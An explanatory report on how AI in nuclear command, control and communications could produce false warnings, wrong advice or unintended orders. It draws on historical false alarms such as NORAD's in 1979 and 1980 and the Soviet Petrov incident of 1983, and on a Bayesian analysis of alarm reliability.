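# How AI in Nuclear Command and Control Could Produce False Warnings, Wrong Advice or Unintended Launch Orders

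## What nuclear command systems do and where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Military planners, most openly in the United States, now want artificial intelligence to do more of it, and arms-control researchers worry about what happens when the AI's output is wrong.

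Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and the officers in charge of the weapons say that a human will always make that decision. A machine with no launch authority could still bring about a launch, mostly by influencing the president's decision. The president has no independent way of knowing whether missiles are on their way. The warning comes up through the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), along with other people's judgment of what it means and a list of possible responses, and the president's order goes back down through the same system. If what the system delivers is wrong, a president could follow every procedure, act in good faith and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

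### The five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes. Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of the forces. Planning produces and revises the war plans from which a president would choose. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources. It includes early warning, the satellites, radars and computers that detect and classify missile launches. Decision-making is the review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out the decision and includes the controls against unauthorised use.

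In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes nuclear command and control from NC3, a distinction that writers on the subject often miss. These five functions make up nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority itself, while NC3 is the equipment, people and procedures that make it possible. A promise to keep AI out of the exercise of authority would therefore still allow AI in most of the equipment.

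The system must meet what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy describe these two demands as opposed. A faster, more automatic system helps with "always" but tends to make "never" harder to guarantee.

### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

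If Russia launched a missile from a silo, an American infrared satellite would detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would later track the missile as it coasted through the middle of its flight. The satellite and radar data both feed the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which combines them to estimate whether North America, or American assets or allies elsewhere, are under attack.

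The official term for using both streams is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Something that fools one kind of sensor will seldom fool the other. Reflected sunlight may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but a radar would find no missile to track. This protection lasts only as long as the two sources stay independent. If one program merges the streams before anyone looks at them, an error in that program can undo the cross-check. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that participants in crisis exercises held by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, asked for separate warning systems that do not all draw on the same AI data sources.

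If the data hold up, officers convene a series of conferences. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes them in a walk-through of a large first strike on the United States. The early conferences assess the warning. A missile attack conference then connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The president hears the assessment and looks at the options, all within the 15 to 30 minutes' warning that Hays allows for an intercontinental attack.

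To order a strike, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and picks an option. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people have to act together, and most American weapons also have an electronic lock that needs the right code. These last checks are strict, but they test only whether the order is genuine, not whether a reported attack is real.

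The harm a false warning can do depends on how a state plans to respond to a real attack. Launch under attack means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land, so that the state can fire its silo missiles before it loses them. (Hays calls this option "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. A state that waits will learn that an alarm was false when nothing explodes, but one that launches under attack may already have fired ballistic missiles, which nobody can call back. The United States deliberately does not disclose which course it would take, and Hays writes that its plans contain elements of each.

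### Three kinds of software

In this field "AI" can mean rule-based software, machine learning or language models, and the differences matter a good deal.

In rule-based software, programmers write the conditions themselves. A rule-based launch detector might flag any heat source that stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves like a climbing rocket. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace a false alarm to the rule behind it. Missile warning has relied on such automation for decades. Hays traces this history from SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data, through early missile-warning radars that used signal processing to filter out clutter, to 1970s satellites whose systems identified missile plumes by their infrared signature.

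In machine learning, developers give a program many labelled examples, such as launches and non-launches, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit them. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers, which handle complicated images and signals much better, but nobody can readily explain why such a network gave a particular answer. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and a deep network offers little of that.

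Language models are a branch of deep learning. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models can answer questions, summarise intelligence and write reports, but they can also produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones.

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "in" nuclear command arises because writers are counting different things. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Three months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a workshop with 30 nuclear and AI specialists, had described AI as already in use at several points in the American nuclear forces. The federation was counting rule-based programs,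 which it calls classic AI, and Shanahan presumably was not. But the federation also thought it likely that the United States is exploring machine learning and deep learning, though it found it unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the family that includes language models. Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress also refers to opportunities for adopting AI and machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which makes Shanahan's "no evidence" of intent look too strong.

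### What the United States uses, explores and proposes

The size of American NC3 is known only from estimates. The Congressional Research Service cites 250 systems, the Federation of American Scientists counts over 200 programs, and Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100. Much of this equipment is old. Participants in the federation's workshop thought that large parts of it were not modern enough to support AI in operations, which leaves some time to decide what the replacements should contain. But replacements are coming, and the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034.

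Situation monitoring has the longest history of automation. Rule-based programs identify a launch, calculate its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described the early-warning technology as semi-automated in November 2026. Machine learning is used in closely related work. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a North American Aerospace Defense Command tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. Hays reports exploratory work on AI that would distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections, as well as Missile Defense Agency experiments with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Using language software to ease communication between operators and machines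 has so far only been suggested.

Force management is the least contentious use of AI in nuclear command systems. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance, in which a program learns from past breakdowns to predict which part will fail next, among the present uses of narrow AI, and participants in the federation's workshop saw little risk in it. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to deal with about 60 disconnected systems that complicate maintenance of its Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging*. An error in force management would be more likely to leave a missile out of service than to launch one.

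Saltini records that both superpowers used the older kind of software in planning during the Cold War, to automate parts of missile targeting and the logistics of launch orders. The newer aim is speed. In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said he wanted to be able to give a president options for carrying out a course of action in a couple of minutes, where the staff might now need a couple of hours. He also wanted to learn the status of his own forces more quickly. Cotton did not specify in these remarks, quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025), what kind of AI would do this.

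Decision-support software summarises, assesses, predicts or recommends, while a person formally decides. Cotton said in October 2024 that his command was developing AI-enabled tools of this sort, under human leadership, but Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. For the future, Hays sketches something closer to a wargame running in near real time, with software that models paths of escalation and simulates an adversary's reaction to an American move. The federation's workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses, partly because of a lack of data. A maintenance program can learn from thousands of failed parts, but there is no comparable record of nuclear crises that ended in war.

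In force direction, proposals would use AI to route orders and confirm that they are real. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a conference in March 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. Hays mentions AI that might strengthen authentication. Neither use appears to be in service. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that by June 2026 nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts to use AI for NC3 cybersecurity had continued.

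No public account describes a language model in use within any of the five functions today. Language models will probably affect nuclear decisions sooner from outside these functions, a prospect Shanahan considers underestimated. Federal agencies are already trying them out. An intelligence analyst with no nuclear duties might use one to summarize reports on troop movements. The summary might then go into a broader assessment that reaches the president with no note of where the wording came from. Shanahan worries that senior leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. A formal inventory of AI within NC3 would not cover this kind of use.

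### What outsiders know of the other nuclear-armed states

There is little public information about other countries. Saltini's November 2023 survey covers the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, but it mostly describes interests that officials and experts have expressed rather than deployed systems. All five states see value in AI for early warning, intelligence, decision support and resilient communications.

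Russian experts say AI is already used to guard fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes, and to support decisions in day-to-day activities and combat management. Some also think it could be used in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. Russia does not disclose whether or how it uses newer AI in nuclear command, so outsiders have to look for hints in remarks by senior officers and the defence industry. Analysts also disagree about how automatic Russia's Perimeter system is. The Soviet Union built it to retaliate after an attack on the leadership.

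Chinese official documents name command and decision-making as major areas of interest for military AI and stress the need for better strategic early warning, but they do not specify what AI would do in nuclear weapons systems. Chinese analysts have called the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions. Some foreign governments and analysts suspect that China is moving towards a policy of launching on warning. If they are right, the quality of China's warning software will matter more.

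French official texts mention using AI to process information and improve early warning, but France has said very little about AI and nuclear weapons together, partly because French officials and experts think the technology is not yet mature. British documents do not explicitly connect AI with nuclear weapons. Saltini's survey does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and even less information is available about them.

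Secrecy is itself dangerous. The federation's workshop noted that governments may assume the worst about a rival, for example that it has wired its launch systems to its early-warning sensors, and may act on that assumption in a crisis even if it is false.

### Four wrong outputs and two ways to get them

A program in this chain can produce a false warning, a false assessment, a bad recommendation or an unintended order, and people would have to catch each one differently.

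A warning is a claim that a physical event has happened, such as a missile launch at a particular place and time, and another sensor can confirm or contradict it. An assessment is a judgement about what the event means, for instance that it is an attack and not a test. It usually depends on somebody's intentions, which satellites do not measure. A recommendation proposes an action. It can be disastrous even when the facts behind it are accurate, because it also depends on the goal that the developers gave the software. A program built to preserve as many missiles as possible will favour early launch more than one built to avoid mistaken war. An order is an instruction to the forces, and it is wrong if the president did not give it or gave a different one. Errors can also pass from one stage to the next, so a false warning may lead to a mistaken assessment and then to an order that the president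 did give.

Any of the four outputs can go wrong through a malfunction or a design failure. A malfunction occurs when hardware, software or data links do not work as designed. A design failure occurs when the system works as designed but still produces a wrong output because of its goal, its data or a correlation it has learned.

In a hypothetical malfunction, a cooling fan stops at a ground station, and a processor overheats and garbles the launch point of an ordinary satellite rocket. The screens then show a missile leaving a silo field. Engineers can replace the fan and the processor, and a second station with working equipment would have shown the correct launch point.

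In a hypothetical design failure, developers train a classifier on simulated attacks and on decades of recorded peacetime launches. The simulated missiles launch in volleys and the recorded rockets launch one at a time, so the program learns that a volley means an attack. A rival state then test-fires twelve unarmed missiles together, and the program reports a nuclear attack with 99 per cent confidence. Diagnostics find no fault because nothing has broken, and a backup computer running the same program gives the same result. Dual phenomenology is little help at first, because the satellites and radars both correctly detect twelve missiles. The mistake becomes clear only when radar tracks show the missiles heading for an empty stretch of ocean, and by then the conferences may have started.

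Engineers usually deal with malfunctions through repair and redundancy, or keeping spare systems in case one fails. NC3 has plenty of redundancy, with duplicate links and alternate command posts, but neither repair nor redundancy may fix a design failure. A second warning program would help with the volley problem only if its developers had used different data or a different method. Certification has a similar gap. Hays describes it as a formal process to ensure that a nuclear warning system will perform exactly as intended and bring no error into the chain of command. The classifier does perform as intended, so its certifiers would catch the fault only if somebody thought to test it on a volley of harmless missiles.

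Malfunctions and design failures are sometimes hard to distinguish. A programming error counts as a malfunction when it makes the program depart from its specification. But a learned classifier has no full specification, only training examples and a measure of how well it fits them. After a false alarm, engineers may find every component working and still have to determine whether the classifier was trained on the right examples.

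## How a faulty computer or program can report an attack

In November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) sent other American command posts false reports of a Soviet missile attack. Malfunctions caused both reports, and neither involved machine learning. The two incidents are still among the best evidence of how a broken warning computer behaves and how people respond to it, because officials investigated both at length and the government has since declassified much of what they wrote. The sensors worked properly both times, unlike in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles. The faults were in the computers between the sensors and the people, where much of the proposed AI would go.

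Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and an alternate centre in Maryland. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the infrared satellites and a radar built to spot submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. Officers at those three posts could therefore compare NORAD's results with the data they received directly.

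### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles apparently launched from submarines. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff at Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new warning software. The test simulated a world war on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial launch messages. Some of the simulation got into the live system, which automatically passed the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do with a real one.

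Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion. It says the test software was already running and its contents moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

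Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed the pattern expected of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, so little on the screens indicated that the alarm was false. NORAD's staff began their alert procedures, and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

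The direct feed from the sensors exposed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no missiles. They judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way after eight minutes, so the two figures may time different moments. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown, writing in the same month as the false alarm, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

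Test data got into the live system twice more the following spring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on 5 March, a computer at a radar site still undergoing trials processed one simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite station in Australia set a switch wrongly during a test and sent out test data as real. Staff caught both errors at once, and on the second day it helped that they had received 72 hours' notice of the test. The Air Force then built a separate test site for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

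### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages for transmission had begun randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

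The first sign came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles, but within two minutes the duty controller had sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, because standing instructions called for this on any indication of attack. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, reports that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles six minutes after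 the first false reading. It also reports that the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles after twelve minutes, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts were by then convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference set off other procedures. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The president's plane taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and Strategic Air Command's alert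 ended a minute later.

NORAD then returned its computers to the 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault, with a software trap meant to stop any false message from going out. On 6 June the fault came back and the trap failed. Strategic Air Command saw warnings of 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon of six and the alternate centre of 2,020, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The conference ended in a few minutes, but the chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records false readings for another ten minutes.

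Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that three observations persuaded the officers that the June data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. In November 1979 only the first of these signs was available, because the exercise data were realistic and appeared at several command posts at once.

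NORAD's own screen was correct throughout June because its data arrived by another route. This helped its staff judge that there was no attack, but it also kept them from seeing what they were sending to everyone else. Nobody fully established the cause. Brown told Carter in July that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, and random twos do not obviously explain readings of six or 9,000.

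It isn't clear which alarm came closer to reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that an aide woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. A count of 2,200 would fit the chip fault that caused the June 1980 alarm, but 250 would not.

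*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists several repairs beyond the chip. The message used to test communication lines was changed so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, a new display showed NORAD what it was transmitting, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's controllers now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before sending crews to their aircraft. Four years later, the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

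### When the faulty part is a learned model

If a learned classifier in this chain decided which infrared signals were missile launches, the hardware around it could still fail as it did in 1980, but the failure would look different to the people on duty.

The faulty chip produced obvious nonsense, including missiles that had landed before anyone saw them fly, but a fault affecting a classifier might go unnoticed at first. Unless its developers give it a way to reject strange inputs, a classifier puts everything it receives into one of the categories it has learned. If a ground station started sending brightness readings on the wrong scale, each reading might still be a permissible number. The classifier would then keep reporting launches and non-launches, perhaps with high confidence, and no error message would appear. Engineers could catch the fault by regularly comparing the classifier's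 answers with known launches, but real launches are rare enough that this might take a while.

Finding the cause would also be harder with a neural network. After the June alarms, technicians checked more than 3,000 wires and specialists examined the suspect chip, its socket and the tarnish on its pins. A neural network's answer depends on a very large number of numerical settings that training has adjusted together, and usually no single one of them contains the mistake. Comparing the stored model with a clean copy would reveal corruption from a memory error at once, but it would not reveal an error caused by mislabelled training data, because both copies would contain it.

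Correcting one error in a warning system can introduce another. A programmer who corrects a rule about sunlit clouds can see which other rules depend on it. But retraining a neural network on extra pictures of clouds changes settings throughout the network, and may also change its response to a submarine launch. Rerunning old tests will reveal a change only in the situations those tests cover. Older software has a milder version of this problem. NORAD's system in 1981 had 84 computers and more than ten million instructions, and the GAO reported in 1985 that the system was difficult to change because its functions were not kept separate.

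One program's error can also become another program's input. The classifier might wrongly report a launch with 97 per cent confidence. A second program might combine that report with troop movements and raise its estimate of an attack. A language model might then write that satellite data indicate a launch, without giving the percentage. An officer would see three outputs that agree, although all three rest on the same mistake. In 1980 the officers could see that the sensor indications contradicted the computer's output because both appeared on the same panels, but merging the data beforehand would have hidden the contradiction.

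Someone could cause any of these faults deliberately by tampering with data or software, and would presumably avoid the nonsensical data that revealed the chip's fault. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of planted false data.

### What a false launch order would require

A broken machine is much less likely to produce a false order than a false warning. Any number the faulty chip put in the missile count made a valid message. But launch orders carry authentication codes, and almost every random string is invalid. The real formats are secret, but a code of eight letters and digits would have about 2.8 trillion possible values.

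A false order would therefore have to come from equipment or people with access to valid codes. It would also need the correct format and a route onto the military's networks. Even then, the launch crews' sealed codes, the two-person rule and the locks on the weapons could still stop it.

These barriers are less independent than they look because every crew checks whether the order is authentic, so an unintended order with valid codes could pass all of them. The two-person rule protects against one person's mistake or malice, but not against an unintended order that both people correctly judge to be authentic. It also doesn't protect against a program putting the wrong strike option into a properly authenticated order.

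AI that only chose routes for encrypted messages could delay or lose an order, but could not forge one without the codes. Using a learned model to decide whether an order was genuine would be riskier, because it would replace an exact code match with an estimate. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that the fixation on AI launching weapons has distracted from more realistic threats. The codes would not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch, which supports that view.

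### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

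Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when they should have blamed the way they had designed parts of the command system. The events of June 1980 fit this argument well. The messages used to test the lines could falsely report an attack, and a conference meant to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off.

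Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. The June 1980 failures weakened his confidence in the computers, but he still trusted the safeguards to prevent anything irreversible. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent. But the GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

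The record of catching false alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 lower-level conferences about possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences. If each alarm had the same independent chance *p* of leading to a launch, the chance that *n* alarms would all end safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability at 5 per cent gives the largest *p* consistent with the record by the usual statistical standard, which is about 2 per cent for the 147 alarms and about 53 per cent for the four serious ones. The true risk may have been much lower, but the counts alone cannot show that it was tiny.

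Sagan notes that a Soviet missile test during one of the false alarms could have made the alarm more dangerous. This was plausible, since a Soviet submarine exercise on 15 March 1980 caused a threat assessment conference of its own. If the exercise had coincided with the false alarm from the test data or the faulty chip, the sensors would have shown activity. However, false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 without leading to a launch.

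One weakness of Perrow's theory is that it gives no accident rate, so decades without an accidental launch can hardly refute it. The American system was also loosely coupled where it mattered most, because starting engines was reversible and a launch still needed a presidential decision. Policy affects how loose the link between warning and launch is. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that adopting launch under attack in the late 1970s weakened the insistence on confirming an attack first.

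Redundancy can cause failures as well as catch them. If two detectors each give two false alarms a year and either can trigger an alert, a command post will get about four false alerts a year. Requiring both to agree removes most of those, but if each detector misses one real attack in 100, the pair will miss nearly two in 100. A fail-safe review, an official search for such weaknesses, therefore has to examine the checks along with the equipment they protect.

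Backups also help less when they share a flaw. Suppose two programs each fail to reject one false alarm in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail on one false alarm in 10,000. If a tenth of their mistakes come from a shared source, such as training data, both will fail on about one in 1,000, and adding a third program with the same flaw will barely lower that rate.

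## How a working detector can report an attack that is not there

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite detected bright infrared light over an American missile field, and a computer south of Moscow classified it as a missile launch. Over the next few minutes, the computer reported four more launches. The United States had not launched any missiles. The crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, so they could not attribute the alarm to a malfunction, unlike NORAD, which traced its false alarms in 1980 to a faulty chip.

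### Sunlight over Montana

The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Their designers knew that sunlight reflected off clouds could resemble a rocket's exhaust, and they tried to prevent such false alarms. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that each satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle from about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. A climbing missile would appear against the black of space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud would have to pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbs much of the infrared light at the wavelengths rocket exhaust gives off.

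That night the satellite on duty, the missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were all in line. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox high clouds could act as mirrors and reflect it straight at the satellite. The clouds would also have been above most of the air that was supposed to absorb the sunlight. The viewing angle meant to suppress glare therefore made it much worse. Forden and colleagues call the clouds a guess, but the guess is consistent with the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic in 1984, so that it could always see the missile fields from a second angle.

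Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that an official commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. That could describe a programming error. But if the software applied the tests its designers had written, and sunlight passed them, this was a design failure rather than a malfunction.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The signal had passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks, which made him suspicious. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could see no missiles. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles. The system was new, and he knew it gave false alarms. Physics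 Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they could have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so at first this was weak evidence against an attack. Petrov later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50.

Podvig writes that the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and that Petrov reported that he judged it false. In the popular version of the story, Petrov instead kept the alarm from his superiors.

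How close this came to war is disputed. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles instead of five. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, because Soviet plans relied on retaliating after an attack had landed. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to be transmitted but did not give one, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's argument is better supported, since it rests on what is known of Soviet procedure, although he describes the record as fragmentary. It is less reassuring about Russia today, because since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not know whether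 the procedures have changed to match.

### The moon and a research rocket

On 5 October 1960, four days after the new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland began initial operations, NORAD received the highest level of alarm because the radar had detected the moon. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, describes how the radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, to catch missiles as they climbed. The rising moon crossed the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, whereas one from the edge of the radar's intended range takes about 0.03 seconds. The computer presumably matched the late echo to a more recent pulse, which would have made the object seem much closer.

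*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the alarm came with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Accounts of the reaction range from calm to near panic. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted where any missiles would land. In 1957 the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had thought of the moon. Engineers soon filtered it out, but satellites and their fragments then set off more alarms until another modification in July 1961.

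Russian radar operators had a harder case on 25 January 1995, when they detected a large rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It happened to resemble an American Trident, a nuclear missile launched from submarines. Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the radar would have detected. The rocket's fourth stage had roughly the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the spent third stage followed it at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The nose cone also came off at a similar height. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion on that route could have blinded the Russian radars.

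Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had left the American silo fields but could not rule out a submarine attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this too, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day after the launch.

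### What one alarm is worth

Petrov was weighing how likely an attack was that night, how likely a real attack would be to look like this one, and how often the system gave false alarms. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines the same quantities:

P(attack | alarm) = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The left-hand side is the probability that an attack is under way, given an alarm. The base rate, *b*, is how often attacks happen, regardless of alarms. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that an attack sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance of an alarm in a given period with no attack.

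The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that one attack is expected every 100 years and that time is divided into ten-minute windows. A century contains about 5.26 million windows, so the chance of an attack in any one of them, *b*, is about 0.00000019. Suppose also that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm per million windows with no attack. That is about one false alarm every 19 years, which would be remarkably good.

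Over a century, this detector would produce an average of 0.99 true alarms and 5.26 false ones, so about 16 per cent of its alarms would be true (0.99 ÷ 6.25). False alarms would outnumber true ones despite the detector's tiny error rate because attacks are so much rarer than quiet windows.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. An alarm means an attack about 2 per cent of the time if one attack is expected every 1,000 years, and about 65 per cent of the time if one is expected every ten years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that thin evidence may leave such probabilities "fuzzy". The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, or about 38 per million windows. At that rate, with the other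 figures unchanged, an alarm would mean an attack about 0.5 per cent of the time. But computer faults caused some of those alarms, so the rate describes the whole warning system and not just its sensors.

The number of missiles an alarm shows also matters. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms typically show only a few. A five-missile alarm from the illustrative detector would then be real about 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 16 per cent. Petrov's remark about five missiles was a good statistical argument, but it depended on his being right about American war plans.

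### A second sensor helps only if its mistakes are its own

A country could add a second sensor with the same error rates and act only when both report an attack. If the sensors' mistakes are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same window only once in a trillion windows, and about 98 per cent of real attacks will still trigger both. A double alarm then means an attack more than 99.999 per cent of the time, which is the statistical case for dual phenomenology.

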